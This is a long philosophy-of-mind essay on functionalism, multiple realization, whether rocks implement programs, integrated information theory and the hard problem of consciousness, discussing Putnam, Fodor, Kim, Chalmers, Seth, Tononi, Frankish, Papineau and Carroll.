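Molecules count as part of a sea slug's memory because of what they do there, and functionalists think something similar is true of all mental states. They think a state is a pain, or a belief that the train leaves at six, because of what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other mental states.

A programmer can usually predict what bubble sort will do without knowing which machine is running it. If minds are like programs, psychologists could work out how people think without first understanding neurons, and something without neurons could have a mind.

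### Putnam's machine tables

Hilary Putnam made the comparison precise in the 1960s, using the kind of table that defines a simple computing machine. Imagine a machine that sells tickets for £2 and accepts £1 and £2 coins:

| Internal state | If it receives £1 | If it receives £2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Moves to B | Gives a ticket and stays in A |
| B | Gives a ticket and moves to A | Gives a ticket and £1 change, and moves to A |

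Being in state B means needing one more pound. The table doesn't specify gears or transistors, so a machine made of either could follow it. Putnam suggested in 1967 that pain is a state in a far larger table, with sensory signals instead of coins, movements instead of tickets, and probabilities instead of certainties. If so, an octopus and a person could both be in that state.

Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected in 1972 that a machine of this kind is in only one state at a time, whereas a person can have a headache, want coffee and believe it is Tuesday all at once. Most functionalists therefore gave up the single table but kept the idea that a mental state's role defines it.

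In "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975), Putnam argued that physical detail can make an explanation worse. He described a board with a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A cubical peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the peg and the board are rigid and the peg's diagonal is about 1.33 inches. A physicist could instead treat both as clouds of particles, calculate every path the peg's particles might take, and find that none goes through the round hole. Putnam thought this was at best a terrible explanation, because it buries the relevant facts, shape and rigidity, among countless irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation also works for a peg of any hard material. Putnam said it wouldn't matter if we were made of Swiss cheese, because he thought psychology was independent of physics in the same way.

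He was right about the peg, but a peg made of butter would squeeze through the round hole. The peg's material has to be rigid, but its other details don't matter. Similarly, a brain's material has to carry signals quickly and keep a record of them, and Swiss cheese can't do either. So the example suggests that many materials could support a mind, but not that any material could.

### Money, jade and pain

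Fodor illustrated his 1974 argument about bridge laws with Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People pay with strings of shells, banknotes and signatures on cheques, so a physical description of everything that could count as a payment would be an endless list of unrelated things, and no law of physics is about that list. Fodor expected the same to be true of beliefs and pains. He concluded that psychology does not reduce to physics, even if every thought is a physical event.

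In 1992 Jaegwon Kim turned this argument against Fodor with the example of jade. Jade is two minerals, jadeite (a silicate of sodium and aluminium) and nephrite (a silicate of calcium and magnesium). If geologists tested a thousand pieces of jade, found that all of them had some property, and then learned that every piece was jadeite, they would have no reason to think that nephrite had the property too. "Jade" is therefore a poor term for stating scientific laws. Kim argued that if human pain and octopus pain have nothing physical in common, we can learn nothing about one by studying the other, and "pain" is as poor a term for stating laws as "jade". There would be a science of human pain and another of octopus pain, and each could reduce to the physiology of its own species.

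Kim's conclusion depends on the assumption that physically different things can't obey the same laws, but they sometimes do. Temperature obeys the same laws in gases and solids, and boiling water and some magnets share a critical exponent. Fodor replied in 1997 that the world is full of stable large-scale regularities with very different small-scale causes, though he admitted he didn't know why. One reason is that small-scale differences can average out, as they do for temperature. Selection can also make different things behave alike. Ticket machines with different mechanisms give the same change because their makers reject any that don't, and natural selection would tend to eliminate animals whose pain didn't make them avoid injury. But selection explains only the similarities it favoured. There may be a few general laws of pain and many more that hold for only one species, which would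 support much of Kim's conclusion.

Elliott Sober answered both Putnam and Fodor in 1999. He argued that the particle account of the peg is still an explanation. It covers fewer cases than the geometrical one but gives more detail about each, and no rule of science makes breadth always matter more than depth. He added that whether a condition is a list joined by "or" depends on the vocabulary, because anyone can introduce a single word for the whole list. These are good replies to the claim that physics cannot explain what psychology explains, but they don't show that the physical explanation is as useful. In Dennett's story of the two black boxes, the scientists had a complete trace of the signals and still could not say why the boxes agreed.

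Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that mental states are realised in as many different ways as this debate assumes. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they count a mental state as multiply realised only if different systems do relevantly the same thing in relevantly different ways. Spring and glue mousetraps meet this standard because they catch mice by different mechanisms, but steel and aluminium corkscrews don't, because both pull out a cork with a rigid screw.

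Brains that seem to perform the same function with different structures often turn out not to. For example, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The adult ferrets could see with it, which looks like the same function in a different structure. But the cells there had organised themselves much like those in an ordinary visual area, and the ferrets saw less sharply than usual, so both the difference in structure and the similarity in function were smaller than they first appeared. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale complained that philosophers describe mental states in less detail than brain states, which makes one mental state seem to have many physical bases.

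These doubts weaken Fodor's case against reduction, but they also remove some of the evidence for functionalism. If every animal known to feel pain does so in much the same way, there is no known example of pain being produced in a very different way. Even the lobster circuits that produced one rhythm with many different settings were all made from the same kinds of neurons and synapses. But people have built computers from gears, valves and transistors, which shows that very different machines can run the same program.

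### Whether a rock runs every program

Putnam later rejected functionalism. In the appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a program that does nothing but alternate between two states, A and B. Light, heat and gravity keep affecting the rock, so its exact physical state is never the same twice. Call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, the range in the second minute s₂, and so on:

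| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| State of the program | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We can define a physical state *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and *b* as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock then alternates between *a* and *b*, as the program requires. The same method works for any other program that takes no input. If having a mind only requires running the right program, the rock would seem to have every mind there could be. John Searle said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar under some interpretation. He concluded that computation depends on an observer and is not a physical feature of the wall.

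Chalmers answers that a program specifies what would happen in other circumstances as well as a single sequence of states. The rock went from s₁ to s₂ because of the particular light and vibrations that reached it, and a slight breeze might have put it in a state that isn't on Putnam's list. Most programs also have states they don't enter on a given run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those states.

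He then shows that Putnam could repair the argument by adding a clock and a dial to the rock. The clock goes through its states whatever happens around it, which makes the rock's changes of state reliable. The dial stays wherever someone sets it, and its other settings can stand for the states that the program didn't enter. A rock with both parts runs every program that takes no input. But these programs are trivial, because each can only go through a fixed sequence of states that eventually repeats.

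A program that takes input is harder for an object to run. A ticket machine that receives only £1 coins alternates between A and B just as the rock does, but it would also give change if it received a £2 coin while in B. Putnam accepted that a rock can't do this. He claimed instead that anything with the right outward behaviour runs the program, whatever happens inside it. Chalmers finds that this is nearly true if the object has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs. For example, one machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. If the first machine had a dial and a record of its inputs, it would by this standard run the second machine's program too.

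Chalmers's solution is to describe minds with programs whose states have many parts, as the states of brains and computer memories do. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect each other as the program specifies for every possible combination of their states, not just the combinations that occur. An object could still meet these conditions without really running the program if every region recorded the state of every other region at each step. But with only three regions, the records would become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer in 100 steps. With as many regions as a human brain has neurons, within about eight steps the records would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

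Chalmers concedes that his definition still lets in these impossibly large systems. It may also exclude some real computers, because they move data around instead of keeping each item in a fixed region. Even so, the reply seems strong. The commuting condition makes the same demand, since it has to hold for every micro state and not just for those that occur. Putnam's map also wouldn't help anyone predict anything by looking at the wall, because matching the wall to WordStar would first require running WordStar somewhere else and writing down its states.

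An observer has some choice about which program to describe a system as running. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir argues that one system can run several programs at once. For example, a gate's output might be high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If "high" counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If "low" counts as 0 and everything else as 1, it computes "or". Both descriptions are correct for every possible input. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter could run two programs and so have two minds, but Shagrir thinks such cases count against the claim that running a program is enough for having a mind. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that a way of dividing a system into states should count only if the system's own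 causal organisation fixes it.

Bishop (2002) raises a different difficulty in *Counterfactuals cannot count* by arguing for a weaker result than Putnam's: over a limited period, any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program running on a given input. If a conscious experience depends only on what actually happens in the brain, not on what would have happened otherwise, this weaker result may be enough for the argument.

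The objection has little force for beliefs and decisions. When we say the woman in the meeting decided to catch her train, we mean partly that she would have stayed if somebody had told her it was cancelled. It is less obvious that what she feels depends on things that don't happen. Tim Maudlin asked in 1989 whether blocking an idle part of a machine could change its experience, and Chalmers says this argument needs a full treatment of its own.

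### Whether brains have software

Like a rock, a brain might not run programs. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that nothing in a brain corresponds to the sharp line between software and hardware. He is arguing against computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness.

Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of neurons signalling partly with nitric oxide, a gas that spreads freely through cell membranes instead of crossing only at synapses. A silicon substitute for a neuron would have to detect the gas in an unmanageable number of places. In another example, some nerve impulses seem to protect neurons from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, so an impulse can be both a signal and cell maintenance. Nothing in evolution required these jobs to stay separate. Over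 time, each process came to depend on many others, which the philosopher William Wimsatt called "generative entrenchment".

The engineer Adrian Thompson configured chips by simulated evolution, keeping the versions that did a task best and varying them at random. Some of the resulting circuits depended on the temperature of the room, and others on where their components were relative to the chip's power supply, dependencies that a human designer would have avoided.

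Seth uses the same considerations against a well-known argument for functionalism. In the argument, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, so it seems odd to suppose that their consciousness fades. Seth repeats Block's objection that the argument assumes its conclusion, since consciousness would change if it depended on the material. He also doubts that such parts could exist, because neurons respond to chemistry, electric fields and fine differences in timing.

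A digital computer constantly corrects small errors so that a program gives the same result on any copy of the hardware. These corrections take energy, and brains use very little. Geoffrey Hinton has described an alternative, "mortal computation", in which a program depends on the particular hardware it runs on and is lost when that hardware fails. Seth thinks that if brains compute at all, they probably do it this way, so nobody could transfer the computation to an ordinary computer.

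One possible answer, from a paper by Rosas, Seth and colleagues, is that a system runs software to the extent that it has a causally closed macro level, whether or not anyone designed it. They also give a reason to expect such levels in living things. An organism has to control itself and its surroundings without using too much energy, and coarse features take less energy to control than fine ones. It is easy to warm a glass of water, for example, but almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in it.

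On this approach, nitric oxide is not necessarily a problem, because adding a variable may close a macro description that isn't closed. Here the variable could be the concentration of the gas in each small region. Seth's examples would then show that the brain's software includes chemistry missing from a wiring diagram, not that the brain has no software.

But with each added variable, the description becomes less like a program and fewer other things could run it. Closure also shows only that certain differences between states of the same brain don't matter, not that silicon could be in any of those states. Seth cites the closures and points out that engineers guarantee them in a working computer, whereas they may be partly or wholly absent in a brain. Nobody has measured them for a whole brain, so the question is open. He says his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible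 but don't disprove it, which seems about right.

Seth favours biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, and he thinks conscious AI is unlikely to result from current lines of development. His examples do not fully support this position. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, comments that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Thompson's chips, for example, were not alive, but what they did depended on their material.

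### The scale with the most integrated causal power

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes a third view, integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on properties that are neither computational nor especially biological. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory, which starts from experience, whereas most theories start from the brain or behaviour. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) list five features that they think every experience has: it exists for its subject, it is specific, it is a single whole, it has definite limits, and it has a structure. The theory turns each feature into a requirement on how the parts of the physical system affect one another.

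The requirement that experience is a single whole leads to a measure of integration, φₛ. Suppose two switches copy each other, so that each takes the other's previous position. If the wire from the first switch to the second is cut and the second receives random signals instead, the probability of its next position falls from 1 to ½. In rough terms, the cut destroys log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. Cutting the other wire does the same, so the pair is integrated. Now suppose the second switch copies the first but has no effect on it. A cut that blocks only influence from the second to the first then destroys nothing, because there is no such influence, so the pair's φₛ is zero. φₛ is also zero for any system, however large, in which signals travel only forwards.

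The theory uses this measure to choose both the boundaries of a conscious system and the scale at which to describe it:

1. Take a set of units and work out how strongly its present state constrains its own past and future states.
2. Consider every way of cutting the set into parts, and find the cut that makes the least difference. The amount lost is φₛ.
3. Repeat this for every other set of units and at every scale. The units could be atoms, neurons or groups of neurons, and a step could last a millisecond or a tenth of a second.
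4. The set and scale with the highest φₛ form a "complex", which is conscious. Anything that overlaps with it is not.

Each unit of a complex must itself be integrated, so grouping unrelated parts can't produce a high score. A further quantity, Φ, is the sum of all the causes and effects that the parts of the complex specify and the relations between them. According to the theory, Φ is the amount of consciousness, and the pattern of causes and effects is what the experience is like.

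The theory therefore disagrees with reductionists who place all causal power at the lowest level. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) objects that they assume this without measuring it, and instead calculates the causal power at each level. The theory also differs from Hoel's revised theory, in which several levels can contribute, because it selects one scale and excludes the rest. But which scale it selects can depend on the details of the formula and the system. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) recalculated an example with a newer version of φₛ and found that the macro description has a higher value than the micro one only for some amounts of randomness.

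Nobody can do the full calculation for a brain. Even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways. The evidence for the theory is therefore indirect. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons but contributes little or nothing to consciousness, and its circuits are mostly separate modules in which signals run one way. In some seizures, huge numbers of neurons fire together and the person loses consciousness, which the theory attributes to the small number of different states left available.

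The theory also inspired a clinical test in which doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. Marshall and colleagues call the resulting index one of the most accurate markers of consciousness in patients who can't respond. Its impressive success supports the idea that consciousness requires activity that is both varied and connected, which is now part of many rival theories too. But the index is not φₛ, so it does not test the claim that only the scale with the highest score counts.

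### A computer that copies a system's behaviour

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) uses the theory to compare a small system with a computer that simulates it. The system has four units, P, Q, R and S, each either on or off. The computer has 117 equally simple units. Four of its registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, and others hold a table of which state follows each of the system's 16 possible states. A selector circuit looks up the next state, and a clock determines when the four registers change. The computer needs eight updates to simulate each step of the system, and it reproduces the system's sequence of states indefinitely.

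The four original units form a single complex with a high Φ for their number. The computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. Marshall and colleagues report that treating groups of its units as larger units doesn't make the computer match the original system, because the integrated groups don't match the parts that do the simulating, and the computer's design forces signals through bottlenecks. When the computer simulated a second four-unit system with a very different causal structure, the computer's own causal structure hardly changed.

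This result shows a disagreement about what makes a higher level real. When read once every eight updates, the four registers follow exactly the same law as P, Q, R and S, as long as nobody changes the program. By the standard of Rosas and colleagues, that is a closed macro process, and the computer is running the original system as software. Integrated information theory does not count the registers as a real higher level, because they affect one another only through the rest of the machine.

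Findlay and colleagues conclude from integrated information theory that a digital computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating every neuron, without having the person's experience. Since this conclusion assumes the theory, it is not independent evidence that computers lack experience. The researchers don't rule out conscious machines, because chips whose physical connections resemble those of a brain might form a large complex, which the theory would count as conscious.

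Tononi and Koch (2014) argue in *Consciousness* that a computer that simulates a brain need not be conscious, just as a computer that simulates a giant star does not bend space-time around itself. A functionalist can reply that some simulations do produce the real thing. For example, a computer that simulates another computer sorting a list has sorted the list. The star comparison should therefore convince only someone who already thinks that consciousness is more like gravity than like sorting.

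### The unfolding argument

The main objection to the theory, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues set out in 2019, relies on the fact that one-way systems always score zero. Signals in a brain often loop back to neurons that were active earlier. But a larger network without loops can do whatever a network with loops does over a limited time, by sending the signals on to a new layer of units at every step. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had already noted that such a substitute has zero Φ even though it is functionally equivalent to the original.

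Suppose someone "unfolded" a person's brain in this way. The new network would answer every question exactly as the person would, including questions about what it saw and felt. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people say and do, so the unfolded network would produce the same laboratory results as the person. Yet the theory says that the person is conscious and the network isn't. Doerig and colleagues concluded that the theory is either false or scientifically untestable.

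Marshall and colleagues think that scientists should first test the theory in healthy adults, who are certainly conscious, and then extend it to cases where nobody can check. Scientists often extend well-tested theories in this way. But a rival theory could make the same predictions about every human brain and a different one about the unfolded network, so tests on people would not show which theory is right.

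The unfolding argument also affects any other view on which consciousness depends on what happens inside a system, and not only on its behaviour, since any such view implies that two systems could behave alike and differ in consciousness. Chalmers's version of functionalism implies this, and so does *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, which distinguishes systems with loops from unfolded ones and from giant tables of answers. The argument is therefore better evidence of the limits of behavioural tests than of a mistake peculiar to integrated information theory. But this theory is more exposed than most, because two systems can go through the same internal states and produce the same outputs, yet differ in integrated information, as *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out.

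Scott Aaronson separately objects that the theory implies consciousness where nobody would expect it. A large enough flat grid of simple logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, would have a higher Φ than a human brain, even if all the gates were idle. Tononi accepted this and said that common sense is a poor guide. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson admires Tononi's consistency but suggests that such a prediction is a reason to reconsider why anyone believed the theory.

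Tononi is right that common sense has often been wrong about science. But his five features of experience also rest on intuition, and they don't determine a single formula, since he and his colleagues have revised the mathematics several times. The grid is a good reason not to rely on the theory for things very unlike a human brain, such as the 117-unit computer.

Even if the theory is correct, much of the comparison with programs still holds, because the theory is about experience. A computer that simulated every neuron of the woman in the meeting, and controlled a suitable robot, would still register that the train leaves at six and get up in time to catch it. If a state counts as a belief or a decision because of what it does, the machine would believe and decide, whatever its Φ.

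## Whether conscious experience follows from the physical facts

Suppose the woman in the meeting has a headache. A robot running a simulation of her neurons would rub its forehead, complain and ask for an aspirin. This would leave open whether its head hurt. Philosophers use "conscious experience" for what it is like to have a headache, smell ammonia or see red, and many think it is the hardest thing to fit into a physical account of a person.

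Fluids were easier to explain than conscious experience. A fluid is whatever flows, pushes on its container and carries heat in certain ways, so physicists can explain it by showing how atoms do those things. Programs and memories can be explained in the same way. Once Kandel's group had shown how a shock changes a sea slug's neurons and makes the slug react more strongly to a touch, no puzzle remained about why those changes counted as a memory.

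In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) calls tasks of this kind the "easy problems" of consciousness. They include explaining how people tell colours apart, report what they feel and control what they do. The "hard problem" is explaining why experience accompanies any of this. Even if neuroscientists traced every step that led the woman to rub her forehead, it would still seem reasonable to ask why she felt pain during those steps.

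### Structure and dynamics

Chalmers argues that this question would remain however much physics advanced. His argument has three premises:

1. A physical description of the world gives only its structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.

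If all three are true, nobody could deduce from the complete physical facts that the woman's head hurts. Concluding that pain is non-physical requires a further premise, that every physical truth follows from the basic physical facts by reasoning alone. Many physicalists deny this premise.

The first premise is a fair account of quantum mechanics. A wave function assigns numbers to arrangements, and the Hamiltonian determines how those numbers change. In the equations, an electron's charge is only a number that determines how strongly it affects electromagnetic fields and responds to them. Physicists may discover new properties, but Chalmers expects that these would also help to explain only how things move and are arranged. The best objection is that matter may also have an inner nature that equations don't describe, and that this nature should count as physical. The argument would not refute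 this view, though few physicalists would recognise it as their own.

The derivations in chemistry and solid-state physics support the second premise. Even superconductivity, which surprised everyone, is a matter of how electrons move. Roelofs's *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* discusses a technical problem found by Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers. Chalmers counts truths about space as structural, but he defines spatial words by the experiences that spatial things cause. If "square" means roughly "whatever normally causes the experience of squareness", a description of a square table already implies something about experience. Roelofs avoids this problem by changing the premise slightly, which seems reasonable because the objection depends on including experience in the physical description from the start.

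Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Experiences have a structure. For example, orange is more like red than like blue, and the most vivid yellow is lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone who saw yellow where others see blue would eventually reveal the difference by how they compared colours. A complete map of such relations might leave only one possibility for what each colour looks like. Integrated information theory goes further and identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects.

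Chalmers replies that one can know all about this kind of structure without knowing what any colour looks like. A map of similarities also wouldn't show that anyone was having the experiences, since a camera's software could contain the same map. Functionalists reject the premise, because they think that explaining the causes and effects of pain is enough to explain pain.

### A duplicate without experience

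The conceivability argument uses an imaginary creature that philosophers call a zombie. It is an exact physical copy of the woman, down to the last electron, and it behaves just as she does, but it has no experiences. Let P be the complete microphysical truth about the world, and Q a truth about experience, such as that her head hurts. The argument is then:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
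2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, experience is not physical.

"Possible" here includes what could happen under different laws of nature. Chalmers doesn't think zombies exist, and expects our laws to rule them out. If his argument works, experience supervenes on the physical facts only because of those laws.

People can be wrong about what they can conceive. Someone may think they are conceiving of a largest prime number until they see Euclid's proof that there isn't one. The idea of a zombie may also contain a contradiction that better neuroscience would reveal. Chalmers answers that more facts about structure and dynamics could never reveal one, because no such fact implies anything about experience. The claim that zombies are conceivable therefore depends on the structure-and-dynamics argument, and functionalists will reject both.

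Carroll (2021), in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, reverses the zombie argument, as several philosophers had done before him. He starts from the premise that physical processes alone could conceivably amount to experience. If that is conceivable, it is possible, and if it is possible, an exact physical copy of a conscious person must be conscious too, so zombies are impossible. The two arguments have the same form but opposite conclusions, which suggests that what people find conceivable here mostly reflects what they already believe.

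The usual objection to the second step is an analogy with water. Before people knew that water was H₂O, they could conceive of its being something else. But if water is H₂O, nothing without H₂O could have been water. Pain might be a brain state in the same way, even though we can conceive of one without the other.

Chalmers replies that someone who conceives of water without H₂O is imagining something possible, a world whose seas contain a different clear liquid, and is mistaken only in calling that liquid water. He thinks no one can make a similar mistake about pain, since anything that feels like pain is pain. A physicalist who grants that zombies are conceivable must therefore say that they correspond to no possibility at all, and Chalmers knows of no other case like that. This is a real difficulty for physicalism, though a physicalist may answer that we think about our own experiences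 differently from how we think about anything else.

The third step may fail if matter has an inner nature that physicists' equations leave out. A creature might then share the woman's structure but lack her experience because its matter had a different inner nature, so it would not be a true physical copy of her. Chalmers accepts this and concludes that either physicalism is false or matter has such a nature.

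### Mary and the colour red

In 1982 Frank Jackson gave the best-known version of Broad's argument about the archangel and the smell of ammonia. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If she already knew all the physical facts and still had a fact to learn, then not all facts are physical.

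Chalmers mentions Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist in nearly this position. Nordby worked on the physiology of vision and had no cones, the retinal cells that colour vision requires.

Dennett objected that readers imagine Mary knowing a great deal instead of everything. If she knew everything, she could work out how red would affect her and recognise it at once, and nobody could fool her with a blue banana. But recognising red by its effects on her is different from having known in advance what it looks like.

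David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow said that Mary gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, instead of learning a fact. But a person can know what a colour looks like without having such abilities. Someone looking at one shade on a large paint chart knows what that exact shade looks like, even if they could not pick it out again a minute later.

A better reply is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Someone with a perfect map of a city may not know which street they are on. When they find out, they learn something, though no street was missing from the map. Chalmers points out that telling Mary where she is would not help her know what red looks like, so her ignorance is of a different kind. Still, the example shows that a person can be ignorant of something without the world containing an extra ingredient. Jackson later gave up the argument and became a physicalist.

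### The comparison with vitalism

People have been confident before that physics could never explain something. In 1891 the biologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a newly divided sea urchin egg, and each grew into a complete larva. He came to believe that no machine could be cut in half and still build a whole animal, and that living things therefore needed a non-material principle, a view called vitalism. Biologists have since explained much of embryonic development by genes and chemical signals between cells, and hardly anyone is now a vitalist. Dennett has suggested that a vitalist might have insisted that explaining what living things do would still leave a "hard problem" of life, and would have been wrong.

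Chalmers answers that vitalists had a different worry, about whether physical mechanisms could carry out growth, reproduction and other activities. They accepted that these activities were what needed explaining, so once biologists found the mechanisms, nothing was left to explain. Broad, for example, was a vitalist but thought that being alive simply meant behaving in certain ways, a view he did not hold about consciousness.

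The answer also applies to Driesch, because he thought no physical mechanism could produce a certain kind of growth. The philosopher Paul Churchland also used light as a comparison, imagining someone in Goethe's time who argued that no physical theory could explain luminosity. Chalmers replies that such a theory would have left out only the experience of seeing light, and experience is what is in dispute.

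The history of vitalism is a good reason to distrust claims about what mechanisms cannot do, but Chalmers's argument is not such a claim. It does assume that we have evidence of something beyond what our brains do. Vitalists had no comparable evidence about life, and the evidence about experience comes entirely from introspection, which some philosophers think is misleading.

### Experience as an illusion

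In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares experience with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. Scientists who saw a convincing demonstration could revise physics, look for a known force that might be responsible, or find out how the performer creates the illusion. Frankish recommends the last approach for experience and calls it illusionism.

On Frankish's view, the woman's headache is a complicated set of brain states that hold her attention, make her irritable and send her looking for aspirin. Introspection summarises these crudely, representing them as one simple painful quality. The brain states are real, but nothing has that quality. Frankish borrows a comparison from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid object that could not exist in three dimensions, but Richard Gregory built an ungainly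 object that looks exactly like it from one angle. Similarly, a brain state may seem to have an impossible property only when viewed through introspection.

Frankish's best argument is that physical causes seem to explain everything people say about their experiences. If aircraft and the planet Venus accounted for every report of a flying saucer, that would be a good reason to stop believing in flying saucers. Chalmers acknowledges the argument's force. It is strong against anyone who thinks that experience is non-physical and has no effects. It is weaker against a physicalist who says that pain is the brain state that makes people complain, because then the pain they report is what causes their reports.

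The obvious objection is that an illusion of pain would hurt. A mirage can look like water without being water, but if it seems to the woman that her head hurts, it does hurt. Frankish answers that "seems" means only that her brain represents itself as having a certain quality and inclines her to judge that it does. Many people find this unbelievable. In IAI's *The demystification of consciousness*, Frankish quotes the philosopher Galen Strawson, who called illusionism "the silliest claim ever made".

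Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, thinks that illusionists should be able to explain why their view strikes people as absurd, and that this is not easy. Replying to his critics in *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish accepts that the intuition is powerful but recommends not trusting it until the illusionist programme has had a chance to succeed. This is a reasonable research strategy, but nobody has yet explained in detail how the brain creates the illusion, so illusionism is not yet a developed theory.

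Illusionism also raises a moral worry, which Frankish (2024) discusses in *The ethical implications of illusionism*. If pain has no felt quality, it may be hard to say why causing it is wrong. An illusionist can answer that it is wrong to put someone in a state they desperately want to end. This seems adequate for people, but gives less guidance about animals whose wants are hard to identify.

### One state and two ways of thinking about it

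The philosopher David Papineau thinks that pain is real, that it feels as it seems to feel, and that it is a physical state. He argues that we are misled because we have two kinds of concept for it. The scientist's kind picks out a state by its physical make-up or its causes and effects. The other kind is a "phenomenal concept", which Papineau uses in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* to answer Jackson and Chalmers.

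Someone who thinks about pain with a phenomenal concept has or imagines a pain and thinks "this feeling". We cannot reason from the scientist's concept of pain to this one. As Papineau points out, it therefore always makes sense to ask whether a creature with some physical property is conscious, even if having that property is all there is to being conscious. On this account, Mary gains a new concept of a state she had already studied.

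Papineau also explains why the identity feels false. Imagining a headache feels a little like having one, whereas thinking about neurons doesn't. People notice that the second thought lacks this feeling and wrongly conclude that what it is about lacks the feeling too. It would be equally wrong to conclude that fire isn't hot because thinking about it isn't.

Sundström (2008), in *Papineau on the problem of consciousness*, objects that this explanation predicts puzzlement where there is none. For example, someone with a toothache might think that this feeling is the most common reason for visiting a dentist. Only the first half of it uses the pain, yet nobody finds the thought mysterious. The objection seems right. Papineau may have explained why physicalism is hard to prove by reflection, but he has not fully explained why so many people find it hard to believe.

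Chalmers objects more generally that Papineau has to accept the identity of pain with a certain brain state as basic. Someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that water is H₂O by finding out which substance fills the seas and freezes at 0 °C, but nobody could work out in this way that pain is a brain state. Elsewhere, scientists call a basic connection a law of nature, and a law connects two different things. Chalmers writes that it is "more akin to theft than to honest toil" to call this connection an identity instead.

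Papineau replies that identities don't need explaining. We can ask how we know that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, but it would be odd to ask why he is. Physicalists also have a positive reason to accept that pain is a brain state. Pain can then make people seek aspirin without competing with the brain as the cause, whereas in Kim's argument the two compete. This is a decent reason, since scientists often accept an identity because it simplifies a causal explanation. But it supports the identity only for someone already confident that pain has physical effects and that physics is causally closed.

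In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia argues that no position between illusionism and the rejection of physicalism is stable. If introspection presents pain as non-physical, a physicalist has to say that introspection is wrong. In *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent*, Byrne answers a related argument of Tartaglia's by saying that phenomenal concepts are neutral, and present pain as neither physical nor non-physical. Byrne seems closer to the truth about headaches, because a person with one notices that it hurts and roughly where, and theories about its nature come later.

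### Strong emergence and the laws of particle physics

Others accept that experience doesn't follow from the physical facts. On one such view, experience appears when matter is organised in the right way, under a further law of nature as basic as the laws of physics. Experience would then be strongly emergent, but this leaves open whether it affects anything physical.

Carroll argues that if it does, then known physics must fail inside brains. He calls the relevant theory the Core Theory. It combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity, in conditions where gravity is weak. His argument goes roughly as follows:

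- Experimenters have confirmed the theory for interactions in which particles exchange up to 10¹¹ electronvolts of energy. Chemical reactions in the body involve less than 10² electronvolts, and gravity in a brain is weak, so brains are well inside the tested range.
- Within that range, the theory gives one equation for how any quantum state changes, and a rule for the probabilities of measurement outcomes.
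- If an experience changes what someone says or does, it must change how some particles behave, or at least those probabilities.
- So either experience makes no such difference, or the theory is wrong about brains.

Carroll then considers how the theory might be wrong. An electron's mass or charge could depend on whether it was in a conscious brain, but such changes would violate the conservation of energy unless something mental supplied or absorbed the difference. In the 1890s the physiologist Max Rubner found that the energy a dog gave off matched the energy in its food to within about one per cent. That makes a large mental source of energy unlikely, although the energy needed to nudge a few ions would have been far too small for him to detect.

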